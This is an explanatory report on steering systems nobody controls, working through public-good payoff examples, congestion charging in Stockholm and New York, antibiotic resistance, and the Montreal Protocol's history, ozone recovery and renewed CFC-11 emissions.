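# Steering systems nobody controls: the record on ozone depletion, antibiotic resistance, financial contagion and internet protocols, and what it suggests for AI agents

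## What does it mean to steer a system that nobody controls?

A system is *emergent* when its overall behaviour results from the separate choices of many actors, such as people, firms and governments, none of whom designed it. Road traffic, financial markets and the internet are examples. Emergent systems can cause harm that none of the actors wanted, and because nobody runs these systems, nobody can stop the harm simply by giving an order.

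Governments, engineers and doctors have still tried to redirect such systems. Four of these efforts have long records: ending the destruction of the ozone layer, slowing the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, containing financial panics, and changing the internet's protocols (the shared rules by which computers exchange messages). These records are also relevant to the newer problem of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code or making purchases to reach a goal. Growing numbers of agents work for many different owners, and it is unclear what could redirect them as a population if their combined behaviour became harmful.

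### City traffic as an example

On a crowded motorway, a jam can form without an accident or roadworks. *Statistical Physics of Vehicular Traffic and Some Related Systems* describes how these "phantom jams" arise. Small fluctuations in a smooth flow produce a dense patch of cars, which becomes a jam and travels backwards along the road until it dissolves. A series of aerial photographs of a multi-lane highway captured one such jam from start to finish. City congestion is easier to explain, but it also arises from the separate actions of many drivers. Each driver picks the route and hour that suit them, considering their own delay but not the delay they cause to everyone behind.

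*Steering* a system means changing where it is heading without directing each actor in it. Its tools are *levers*, measures that change what many actors do, such as trade rules, default settings, subsidies or published measurements. Steering is more modest than *central control*, in which one authority can command all the actors and enforce its commands. Central control of traffic, for example, would mean an office that gave every driver a route and a departure time and could enforce them.

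Stockholm used a price to steer traffic in January 2006, when it began charging drivers €1 to €2, depending on the hour, each time they crossed a ring of toll points around the inner city. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) found that weekday crossings settled at about 21% below their 2005 level. Officials left drivers to decide how to adjust. Nearly all the commuters who gave up driving across the ring moved to public transport, while people on shopping and leisure trips mostly went somewhere else or went less often.

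Steering still needs some authority, such as the Swedish state's power to make drivers pay. No such authority exists over countries. CORE Econ's *Modelling the global climate change problem*, a unit in an open-access economics textbook, points out that there is no world government to take a law-breaking government to court.

### The collective-action problem

A *collective-action problem* is a situation in which everyone would gain if all held back from a harmful activity, but each actor gains by not holding back. Suppose ten actors, such as countries, firms or drivers, face this choice. Each one that holds back gives up 4 units of benefit and provides 1 unit to every actor, including itself. An actor that holds back alone therefore has a net loss of 3. If all ten hold back, each gives up 4 and receives 10, for a net gain of 6.

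If *k* of the other nine hold back, an actor that joins them ends up with *k* + 1 − 4, or *k* − 3, while an actor that stays out ends up with *k*. Staying out is therefore better by 3 whatever the others do. Even if all nine hold back, the tenth gets 9 by staying out and 6 by joining. If five of the ten hold back, they gain 1 each, while the other five gain 5 each.

Economists call this a public good game. CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation* gives the example of four farmers who can contribute to an irrigation project. Each contribution costs the farmer $10 and raises the value of the crop on each of the four farms by $8. A farmer who contributes alone loses $2, but if all four contribute, each gains $22. Yet each farmer is always $2 better off not contributing, whatever the others do.

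A lasting change in the payoffs helps. In the ten-actor example, a penalty above 3 for staying out makes holding back the better choice, and the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty follow the same logic. A cheaper substitute also works if it cuts the cost of holding back from 4 to below 1, because an actor then gains even when it acts alone. People also cooperate more than this arithmetic predicts. CORE Econ reports that in laboratory versions where two players meet once, a fifth or more cooperate, and that the figure rises to around half when they play the same opponent repeatedly. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career studying groups of farmers and fishers who managed shared water, forests and fishing grounds without a private owner or a government in charge. Her *Beyond Markets and States* (2009) reports that merely letting people talk to each other reduced overharvesting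 in experiments, although standard game theory predicts that talk without enforcement changes nothing.

Those findings apply only partly to global systems. The communities that Ostrom studied could usually keep outsiders away from the resource, but nobody can be kept from using the atmosphere. Members of those communities were also willing to punish rule-breakers at a loss to themselves. Some of the communities still failed, and south Indian villages with extreme inequalities of land and caste had more conflict over water.

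### The coordination problem

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, although more than 90% of them had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. A driver who moved over alone would have caused a crash, so the government made everyone switch at the same time. At 04:50 on 3 September 1967 the few vehicles allowed on the roads stopped and crossed to the other side, and at 05:00 they drove on. The change was unpopular (83% had voted against it in a 1955 referendum) and costly, since workers had to remove or replace some 350,000 signs. But from that morning no driver had anything to gain by keeping left, and the new rule needed hardly any enforcement.

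This is a *coordination problem*, in which each actor is willing to change if enough others do. The ten-actor example becomes one with a small change. Switching still costs an actor 4, and each actor that switches still creates a benefit of 1 for itself and for each of the others, but now only actors that have switched receive these benefits. Messaging apps and technical standards work roughly like this. They have a *network effect*, meaning that they become more valuable to each user as more people use them.

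| Others who have acted | Collective action: hold back | Collective action: stay out | Coordination: switch | Coordination: stay put |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The two problems look identical at the start, since in both, acting alone loses 3 and acting together gains 6, but they differ further down the table. In the coordination problem, once four others have switched, any remaining actor does better by switching too. The last actor gains 6 by joining the others, whereas the last actor in the collective-action problem gains 3 by not joining them. A coordination problem therefore has two stable outcomes, nobody switched and everybody switched, and a population can stay in the worse one for a long time simply because everyone expects everyone else to stay there.

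The intervention in a coordination problem can therefore be temporary. It may be enough to set a common date for switching, or to subsidize the first few actors and stop paying once the rest have followed. A common date does much less for a collective-action problem, because even if ten actors all agree on one, each is still 3 better off breaking the agreement when it arrives.

Collective-action problems and coordination problems are hard to tell apart in practice, because the difference depends on what the actors want and what they expect of each other. CORE Econ models climate policy between two large countries as a collective-action problem, as a coordination problem, and as a third kind of problem. In the third, each country would cut its emissions to avert catastrophe if it were certain that the other would not, so each waits for the other to go first. The same negotiations could fit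 any of the three models, and an intervention that suits one may fail in another.

### Evolution against the remedy

Bacteria and insects can evolve resistance to the measures used to control them, which makes some systems hard to redirect even when all the people involved agree. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of this in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945). He imagined a Mr X who buys the drug for a sore throat and takes too little. The dose fails to kill the streptococci but is enough "to educate them to resist penicillin". Mr X then infects his wife, penicillin fails to cure her, and she dies.

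*The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* explains how pests become resistant, and the mechanism is the same for microbes. The chemical removes the individuals that respond to it, and the survivors' offspring inherit whatever protected their parents. A made-up example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that one bacterium in a population of a million is resistant and that a drug kills 999 of every 1,000 of the rest. The first treatment leaves about 1,000 ordinary bacteria and one resistant one, so the resistant share rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. If the survivors grow back to a million and are treated again, about half of those left are resistant. After a third round, nearly all are.

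So the remedy becomes less effective with use, and the better it kills, the more strongly it favours whatever it cannot kill. How fast this happens depends on the remedy. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, observe that resistance to a drug typically appears soon after the drug comes into use, whereas resistance to vaccines has only rarely emerged. Their first reason is that vaccines tend to act before an infection has taken hold, when there are fewer microbes and so less chance that one is resistant. Their second is that vaccines provoke an immune response against many parts of the microbe at once, whereas a drug tends to attack very few. In the made-up example, if a microbe needed two independent changes to survive, each present in one in a million, only one in a million million would have both.

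Managing evolution is often also a collective-action problem. Mr X's use of penicillin led to the resistance that harmed Mrs X. *The economics of managing evolution* (Day, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) found that slowing resistance is worthwhile for the individual decision-maker if it extends the useful life of the drug or pesticide by a large enough percentage. But a doctor or farmer who shares that resource with thousands of others gets only a small part of the gain.

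People adapt to measures too, though deliberately. Stockholm at first exempted alternative-fuel cars from its congestion charge, and their share of crossings rose from 2% in 2006 to 14% in 2009. The planners had wanted more of these cars, but when people adapt in ways that work against a measure's purpose, they weaken its effect, much as resistance weakens an antibiotic's.

### What counts as success

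Anyone who claims that somebody redirected a system has to show that the outcome changed, and say what it changed relative to, how long the change lasted and which measure caused it.

The outcome to measure is the harm itself, such as the amount of traffic, rather than activity around it. In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter lower and midtown Manhattan. A year later the MTA, the transport authority that collects the toll, reported net revenue of over $550 million. That figure shows that drivers paid, but finding out whether they drove less or moved faster requires separate data.

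It also needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the measure. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, found that average speeds in the toll zone at weekday peak hours rose about 18%, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour. But traffic in most American cities was faster in January and February than in the months before. The researchers therefore compared New York with a "synthetic" version of itself, a weighted blend of traffic in Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore, and estimated a gain of 15%. In Stockholm, seasonal changes made the charge look less effective than it was. Daily crossings climbed from just over 300,000 in January 2006 to almost 400,000 in May, and some observers concluded that the charge was losing its effect. Most of the climb was seasonal, since traffic rises every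 spring. Compared with the same months of 2005, the reduction shrank from 28% in January to 23% in February, because drivers had overreacted to the new charge, but it stayed between 20% and 22% from March to June.

Global systems rarely allow such comparisons. There is no second ozone layer to serve as a control, for example. *Lessons from oncology* describes the same problem for resistance in farming and public health, where researchers can seldom replicate populations or test a strategy by experiment. It turns to cancer instead, because each patient in a trial is a separate case of evolution under treatment. For the ozone layer or a banking system, researchers usually have to use a model to estimate the counterfactual, so their conclusions depend on the model's accuracy.

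Early effects can fade, and the New York estimate covers two months. In Stockholm, the raw reduction shrank from 21% in 2006 to about 18% in 2008 and 2009, but employment in the county was growing, which brought more cars. After Börjesson and colleagues adjusted for jobs, fuel prices and car ownership, the reduction was 21.4% in 2006 and 22.3% in 2011.

Attribution is often the hardest part because measures tend to be introduced together. Stockholm had added bus lines in anticipation of its congestion charge, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. The Stockholm evidence is unusually good because the charge was removed and later restored for political reasons. It began as a trial and lapsed at the end of July 2006, and traffic rebounded immediately. When the charge returned in August 2007, crossings that month were again 21% below those of August 2005. Even so, traffic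 in the year without a charge stayed 5 to 10% below its old level. Perhaps some drivers had discovered alternatives they preferred, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

The answers to these questions lead to one of four grades.

| Grade | What happened to the harm |
| --- | --- |
| Reversed | It is shrinking or has ended, and without the measure it would have continued |
| Contained | It stays within limits or has stopped spreading, but the pressure behind it remains |
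| Slowed | It is still growing, but less quickly than in the counterfactual |
| Not redirected | Nobody can show a difference from the counterfactual |

Congestion in Stockholm counts as "contained" because the charge held traffic down for years, and most of the traffic returned as soon as the charge stopped. Each grade applies to one harm over one period, so one case can have several grades. "Not redirected" means the evidence doesn't show that a measure redirected the system, though the measure may have had an effect too small or too entangled with other causes to detect.

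Signatures and promises don't count toward a grade. In the ten-actor example, every actor has good reason to sign but then gains 3 by not complying. The record of treaties supports this caution. Steven Hoffman, who led a ten-year synthesis of 224 quantitative evaluations, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that only trade and finance treaties were associated with achieving their goals. According to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* (2025), Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater describe environmental diplomacy in similar terms, as many meetings and decisions with very little effect in the world.

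### Why these four cases

Ozone depletion, antibiotic resistance, financial panics and internet protocols are worth comparing because in each case many independent actors caused a harm or a deadlock, someone intervened in identifiable ways, and researchers measured what followed. The problems differ in structure. Protecting the ozone layer was mostly a collective-action problem between countries. Antibiotic resistance is also a collective-action problem, with the added difficulty that bacteria evolve. A bank run is a coordination problem in which depositors who would otherwise leave their money in the bank rush to withdraw it because they expect others to. New internet protocols have to overcome the network effect of the old ones. The systems also change at different speeds, from hours in a panic to decades in the stratosphere, and they differ in whether they have a *chokepoint*, a place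 where a few actors can change the behaviour of many.

Any one of these four cases would be misleading on its own. Greenhouse gases have proved far harder to cut than ozone-destroying chemicals, partly, as CORE Econ notes, because substitutes for those chemicals were already well developed, so the ozone treaty doesn't show that diplomacy can solve problems of this type in general. The four cases are also not a random sample. Each is well documented because the harm was serious and somebody acted on it, so the share of successes among them doesn't show how often such efforts succeed.

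## How did the world phase out most ozone-destroying chemicals?

A layer of ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, lies between about 10 and 50 kilometres above the ground and absorbs nearly all of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. During the 20th century, people released chemicals that destroy this layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their production and consumption of CFCs. By 1992, developed countries had agreed to stop almost completely by the end of 1995, and developing countries accepted a later deadline.

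### How chlorine destroys ozone

A CFC molecule contains carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and it is very stable. CFCs don't burn or poison people, so refrigerator makers preferred them to the flammable or toxic fluids they had used before. But the same stability means that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, and rain doesn't wash them out. They drift up into the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl). That atom destroys ozone (O₃) in a repeating cycle:

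- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. Chlorine is a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in an inactive compound such as hydrogen chloride. Bromine from halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, works in a similar way.

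The loss is faster over Antarctica. The winter stratosphere there is cold enough for clouds of ice and nitric acid to form. The inactive compounds react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy much of the ozone within weeks and create the seasonal "ozone hole".

A tonne of CFCs does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it escapes. A country that gave them up alone would therefore pay the whole cost of doing so but share the benefit with every other country, as each actor does in the ten-actor example.

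### From hypothesis to treaty

The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and an executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a US Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". American consumers still soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). Researchers had already linked ozone loss to skin cancer, which people feared, and spray cans were easy to give up. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in all but essential uses.

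The United States then accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but the European Community relied on voluntary codes. Britain was especially reluctant because it earned foreign exchange from CFC exports and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, a major producer. In 1982, members of the US delegation to international talks indicated that, given what they had since learned, they would not have banned the aerosols. A year later the United States changed course and asked other countries to copy its ban, a step that would have cost Americans almost nothing. The talks stalled. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and to exchanging information, and set rules for negotiating stricter agreements later, but contained no limits on CFCs.

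Two months after that, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole. Ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% between 1957 and 1984. When serious negotiations began in December 1986, the United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95% and the European Community wanted to freeze them. They settled on a 50% cut in September 1987, at a meeting of more than sixty countries in Montreal.

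The resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol, took effect in 1989. In London in 1990, its members agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, with the European Community now pressing for a firm timetable. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they agreed on an even earlier date.

### What the treaty required

The first limits were modest and covered five CFCs and three halons. Members had to cut the CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998 and hold the halons at their 1986 level from 1993. The limits applied to both production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply by closing a factory and importing the same chemicals. Each limit applied to the total for a group of chemicals, weighted by the damage each one does, so countries could start with those that were easiest to replace. Governments chose their own methods. According to the OECD's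 *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), these included taxes, quotas, import bans and voluntary agreements with industry.

Members could then tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Changing the deadline for a chemical already on the list requires only an *adjustment*, which binds every member six months after a meeting adopts it. A majority can pass an adjustment, but in practice members have decided by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which is much slower and binds only the countries that ratify it. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment.

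| Chemicals | First limit for developed countries | Their deadline for phase-out, as of 1997 | Deadline for developing countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five main CFCs | Halve by 1998 | End of 1995 | 2010 |
| Three main halons | Freeze from 1993 | End of 1993 | 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Cut 85% by 1995 | End of 1995 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | Freeze in 1993 | End of 1995 | 2015 |

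Countries outside the treaty faced trade restrictions. From January 1990, members could not import the main CFCs and halons from non-members, and from January 1993 they could not export to them. The import ban later extended to products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have affected much of the world's electronics. Technical experts advised against this in 1993 because CFC solvents leave no detectable trace on a finished circuit board. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

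Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person got ten extra years. India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90% of the CFCs. The delay allowed Chinese consumption of CFCs and halons to nearly double between 1986 and 1994, while the European Community's fell by 88%. By 1997 African governments were objecting to imports of used refrigerators, which kept their countries dependent on chemicals that the rest of the world was abandoning.

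Extra time was also not enough to persuade most developing countries to join. Very few besides Mexico joined before 1990, and India and China made clear that they would need money. The London meeting therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra expense of converting a factory. The fund's budget for the first three years was $160 million, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Developed and developing countries each have seven seats on the fund's committee, and if it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of each group. Payments were slow at first, but contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008).

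The treaty also requires its members to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. Some panels study the ozone layer and the effects of its loss, and others report on the availability and cost of substitutes. About 230 scientists from 30 countries worked on the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the tenth in the scientific series. Its chronology lists scientific reports in 1989, 1991 and 1994, and members tightened the limits the year after each one. Negotiators regularly had recent evidence when they made these decisions, though the timing doesn't prove that the reports caused them.

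### How trade restrictions changed the problem

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, argues that the trade restrictions turned a collective-action problem into a coordination problem. With trade restrictions added to the ten-actor example, an actor that holds back still loses 4 and gives everyone 1, but each actor that has joined the agreement also lowers the payoff of each actor that has not by 0.5.

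If *k* others have joined, an actor that joins them still ends up with *k* − 3. An actor that stays out gets *k* from the others' restraint and loses 0.5*k* to their restrictions, which leaves it with 0.5*k*. Joining is better when *k* − 3 > 0.5*k*, or *k* > 6.

| Others who have joined | Join | Stay out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 4.5 |

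The tipping point is six members. With seven, each remaining actor does better by joining, and every new member makes staying out less attractive relative to joining. With fewer than six, the restrictions are too weak to attract anyone, so "nobody joins" remains a stable outcome. A penalty of 0.3 instead of 0.5 would be too small, because even the last actor would get 6.3 by staying out and only 6 by joining.

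A treaty can remove the risk of going first by taking effect only once enough actors have signed. If no obligations apply until seven have signed, an actor that signs too early loses nothing, and the seventh gains 3 by signing. The Montreal Protocol had a similar rule, which required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Outside money can also help. A payment of 2 for joining would lower the tipping point from six members to two. The Multilateral Fund seems to have had this effect. According to the OECD, it was critical to bringing in India and China, after which the trade restrictions made membership worthwhile for practically everyone else.

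The example assumes that outsiders don't retaliate. If each outsider imposed the same cost of 0.5 on each member, joining would be worthwhile only once eight others had joined. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) tested such arrangements in a laboratory, where players voted on whether to link trade to contributions to a public good. Groups attempted the link less often when it required enough votes to pass the tipping point than when a single vote was enough, but they were more likely to end up cooperating and did better overall.

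A threat to stop trading is also hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the country that made it. Barrett argues that the threat in the ozone agreement was believable because of *leakage*, the movement of a harmful activity to places without limits. If CFC production had moved to non-members, members would have lost the industry without saving the ozone layer, so blocking imports from non-members was in their interest.

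South Korea shows the effect of the restrictions most clearly. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the switch to cost far more than the Fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets, and it joined in 1992. Statistical evidence also supports the tipping point. Wagner (2015), cited by Barrett and Dannenberg, found that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt.

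This evidence still doesn't isolate the effect of the trade measures. Korea also stood to gain technical help and ten extra years to comply, and the OECD concluded that nobody could separate the contributions of the various incentives. Barrett writes that the restrictions were never imposed because the threat was enough. That is hard to reconcile with the import bans that began in 1990, unless Barrett means that countries joined before the bans reduced their trade much.

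### Why the first countries acted

A tipping point explains why the last countries joined the treaty, but not why some countries acted while membership was still small. Accounts differ on why those countries acted, especially the United States.

Sunstein argues that the United States simply had more to gain than to lose. The EPA's estimates at the time looked like this:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
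| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefits to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 21 | 21 |

On these figures, acting alone was worth 65 times what it cost the United States, so the country was never in the position of the actors in the ten-actor example. It still wanted a treaty, because growing emissions elsewhere would eventually have cancelled out almost everything it achieved. The figures are open to challenge because they count skin cancer deaths as late as 2165 and give unusually high weight to distant benefits. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, also criticized cost-benefit analysis itself as unreliable. But even if the benefits were overstated tenfold, they would still have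 exceeded the cost of acting alone.

The calculation is less useful for explaining the timing. Americans were just as vulnerable to skin cancer in 1982, when their negotiators were having doubts about the aerosol ban. The United States had also taken its position before the decisive study was done. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to stand by the original American proposal, while the budget office and the EPA argued over it inside the administration. The Council of Economic Advisers then found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, which settled the dispute in favour of strict controls. American self-interest also does not explain why Britain, which faced more skin cancer too, resisted for so long.

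Commercial interests explain more of the British position, and perhaps the American one. In October 1986 DuPont announced that, with the right incentives, substitutes for the main CFCs could be on sale in large quantities within five years. It also backed an international freeze. CFCs were not especially profitable, and a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes that American firms were well placed to sell. Some Europeans suspected that American firms had already developed the substitutes in secret. By 1990 Imperial Chemical Industries saw that it could sell substitutes too and changed its position, and the British government's position also shifted.

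But governments went much further than the freeze DuPont had supported. The prospect of substitutes had made the first limits acceptable, but many substitutes came after the treaty, when the limits gave thousands of firms a reason to find more. In 1987 American industries that used CFCs all argued that they had no affordable alternatives. Two years later DuPont expected methods without any fluorocarbons to replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and by 1993 it had raised that estimate to 49%. Electronics firms, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or changed their production so that the boards needed less cleaning. Texas Instruments saved over $300,000 a year this way.

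Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) emphasizes the role of authoritative scientific assessments. In 1986 an international review led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. This gave negotiators a shared starting point that they had lacked in the early 1980s. The ozone hole attracted far more public attention, but scientists had not yet established its cause when the negotiators met in Montreal in 1987. The Ozone Trends Panel identified CFCs as the main cause in 1988, so its findings can help to explain the full phase-out that members agreed in 1990, but not the 50% cut of 1987. Scientific agreement alone also didn't determine the size of that cut, because the same evidence was compatible with the freeze that the European Community wanted.

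The choice of 50% owed much to diplomacy. *Ozone Diplomacy*, by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, describes months of work to build support for deep cuts. Benedick had an obvious interest in stressing the importance of negotiators, but Parson, who had no such interest, also gave most of the credit for the 50% cut to a group of activist US officials who held to an extreme position despite growing opposition at home and abroad. Skilful negotiation cannot fully explain the cut, however, because American diplomats had pressed for controls from 1983 to 1985 without success.

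The basic chemistry and the American interest in avoiding skin cancer were both present during the stalemate, so they cannot alone explain the later agreement. Between 1985 and 1987, scientists discovered the hole, the 1986 assessment came out and DuPont changed its position. These events came so close together that we cannot tell from the history of one treaty which of them was necessary. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* (2019) lists most of these conditions and concludes that they made the ozone problem much easier than its global scale suggests. Barrett agrees that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, but adds that the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

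### The ozone layer without the treaty

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a "world avoided" in which nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3% a year. Their model let chemistry, radiation and air movement affect one another. These interactions matter because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. When ozone disappears, the air cools and its circulation changes, which can cause further ozone loss.

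In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar losses, which in reality are seasonal, lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed constant until about 2053, then fell to nearly zero within five years once the air was cold enough for the chemistry that causes the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the summer radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes. According to the 2022 assessment, with the treaty in place, ozone across most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Controlling ozone-destroying chemicals, which are also powerful greenhouse gases, will avoid an estimated 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by mid-century, according to the same assessment.

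The 67% figure depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 3% a year, production in 2065 would be about ten times its 1987 level. Governments would also probably have acted as a sixth of the ozone layer disappeared, and several had restricted aerosols long before the treaty. Newman and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of all regulation, which is larger than the effect of the Montreal Protocol alone. On the other hand, earlier models may have been too optimistic. The EPA had projected a loss of 15.7% by 2050 without controls, slightly less than the newer simulation showed for 2020. In the late 1980s, expeditions to the Antarctic and the Arctic found that ozone was already disappearing faster than the models of the time predicted.

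Slaper and colleagues (1996), whose results the OECD reports, projected skin cancer rates with and without the changes that followed the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Without any restrictions, the rate would quadruple by 2100. Under the protocol's original terms, it would still double. Under the limits that members had agreed by 1992, it would peak at about 10% above its starting level around 2060 and then decline.

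## Is the ozone layer recovering, and what has the agreement missed?

Ozone over Antarctica has begun to recover, mainly because levels of ozone-depleting substances are falling. But by measuring the air, scientists have found large emissions that were missing from governments' reports under the treaty. Factories in eastern China very probably resumed making a banned CFC, and chemical plants leak far more of the chemicals exempted from the treaty than negotiators assumed. Emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, are about fourteen times what governments report.

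### Signs of recovery

CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the ozone layer responds slowly to a ban. The amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, later than in the rest of the world.

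Ozone also varies with the weather, so a rise over a decade or two could be chance. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, tested this with a method climate scientists use to separate human influence from natural variation. They averaged many simulations in which ozone-depleting substances declined but the weather differed. This cancelled out most of the weather and left a "fingerprint", a pattern of the heights and months in which ozone should rise if the decline is responsible. They then looked for that pattern in satellite measurements from 2005 onwards. By 2018 the match was close enough to attribute the recovery mainly to the decline in these substances, with 95% confidence.

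In *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes*, Kessenich and colleagues (2023) found signs of recovery in early spring, but also that October ozone in the core of the hole had fallen by 26% since 2004. They linked the loss to changes in the air descending into the region from above, not to more chlorine. Air movements can therefore keep ozone low in some months and at some heights even as the chemical cause of the hole weakens.

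Ozone depletion still counts as "reversed" on the four-grade scale because the damage has begun to shrink, whereas it kept growing in the simulation without controls.

### The large ozone hole of 2026

The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole covered an average of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, and NASA ranked it seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Its largest single-day extent ranked third, behind 2000 and 2015, according to Sustainability Online's *Antarctic ozone hole closes after reaching third-highest area on record* (2026). Yet the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). Chlorine levels change far too slowly to explain such a large increase in one year.

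The explanation is the polar vortex, a ring of wind that circles Antarctica in winter and spring and traps the very cold air that rapid ozone loss depends on. Large atmospheric waves normally rise from below and disturb the vortex. In August and September 2026 these waves were unusually weak, so the strongest winds stayed several degrees of latitude further from the pole than usual and enclosed a larger area of cold air.

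The relevant comparison is therefore with the hole that the same weather would have produced with more chlorine. Paul Newman, who led the "world avoided" simulation, estimated that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 peak. The 2026 hole was also relatively shallow, and its total mass of missing ozone peaked above average but below that of earlier years with very large holes. Newman considers it a better sign of healing that the hole has been forming later in recent years.

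The same reasoning applies to small holes. WMO's headline presented the 2025 hole as confirmation of recovery, but one mild year is no better as evidence than one severe year. Weather affects other regions too. Steinbrecht (2026) reports that ozone over much of the Northern Hemisphere was up to 30 Dobson units below its 1998–2008 average in 2025, because weak waves carried less ozone towards the pole. (A layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure would measure 100 Dobson units.)

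### Illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 was widely used to make insulating foam, which releases it slowly over decades. Scientists therefore expected some emissions to continue long after 2010, when the last countries were due to stop producing it. They can estimate total emissions from concentrations measured at remote sites such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Roughly 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere breaks down each year, so without emissions the concentration would fall by about 2% a year. If it falls more slowly, the difference shows how much is still being emitted.

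In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Their simplest calculation implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

Changes in air circulation could have produced part of this result, and the researchers' more detailed models suggested that the true increase might be as little as half as large. But circulation didn't explain everything. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants. Old foam seemed an unlikely source for such a sudden increase, so the team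 suspected new production.

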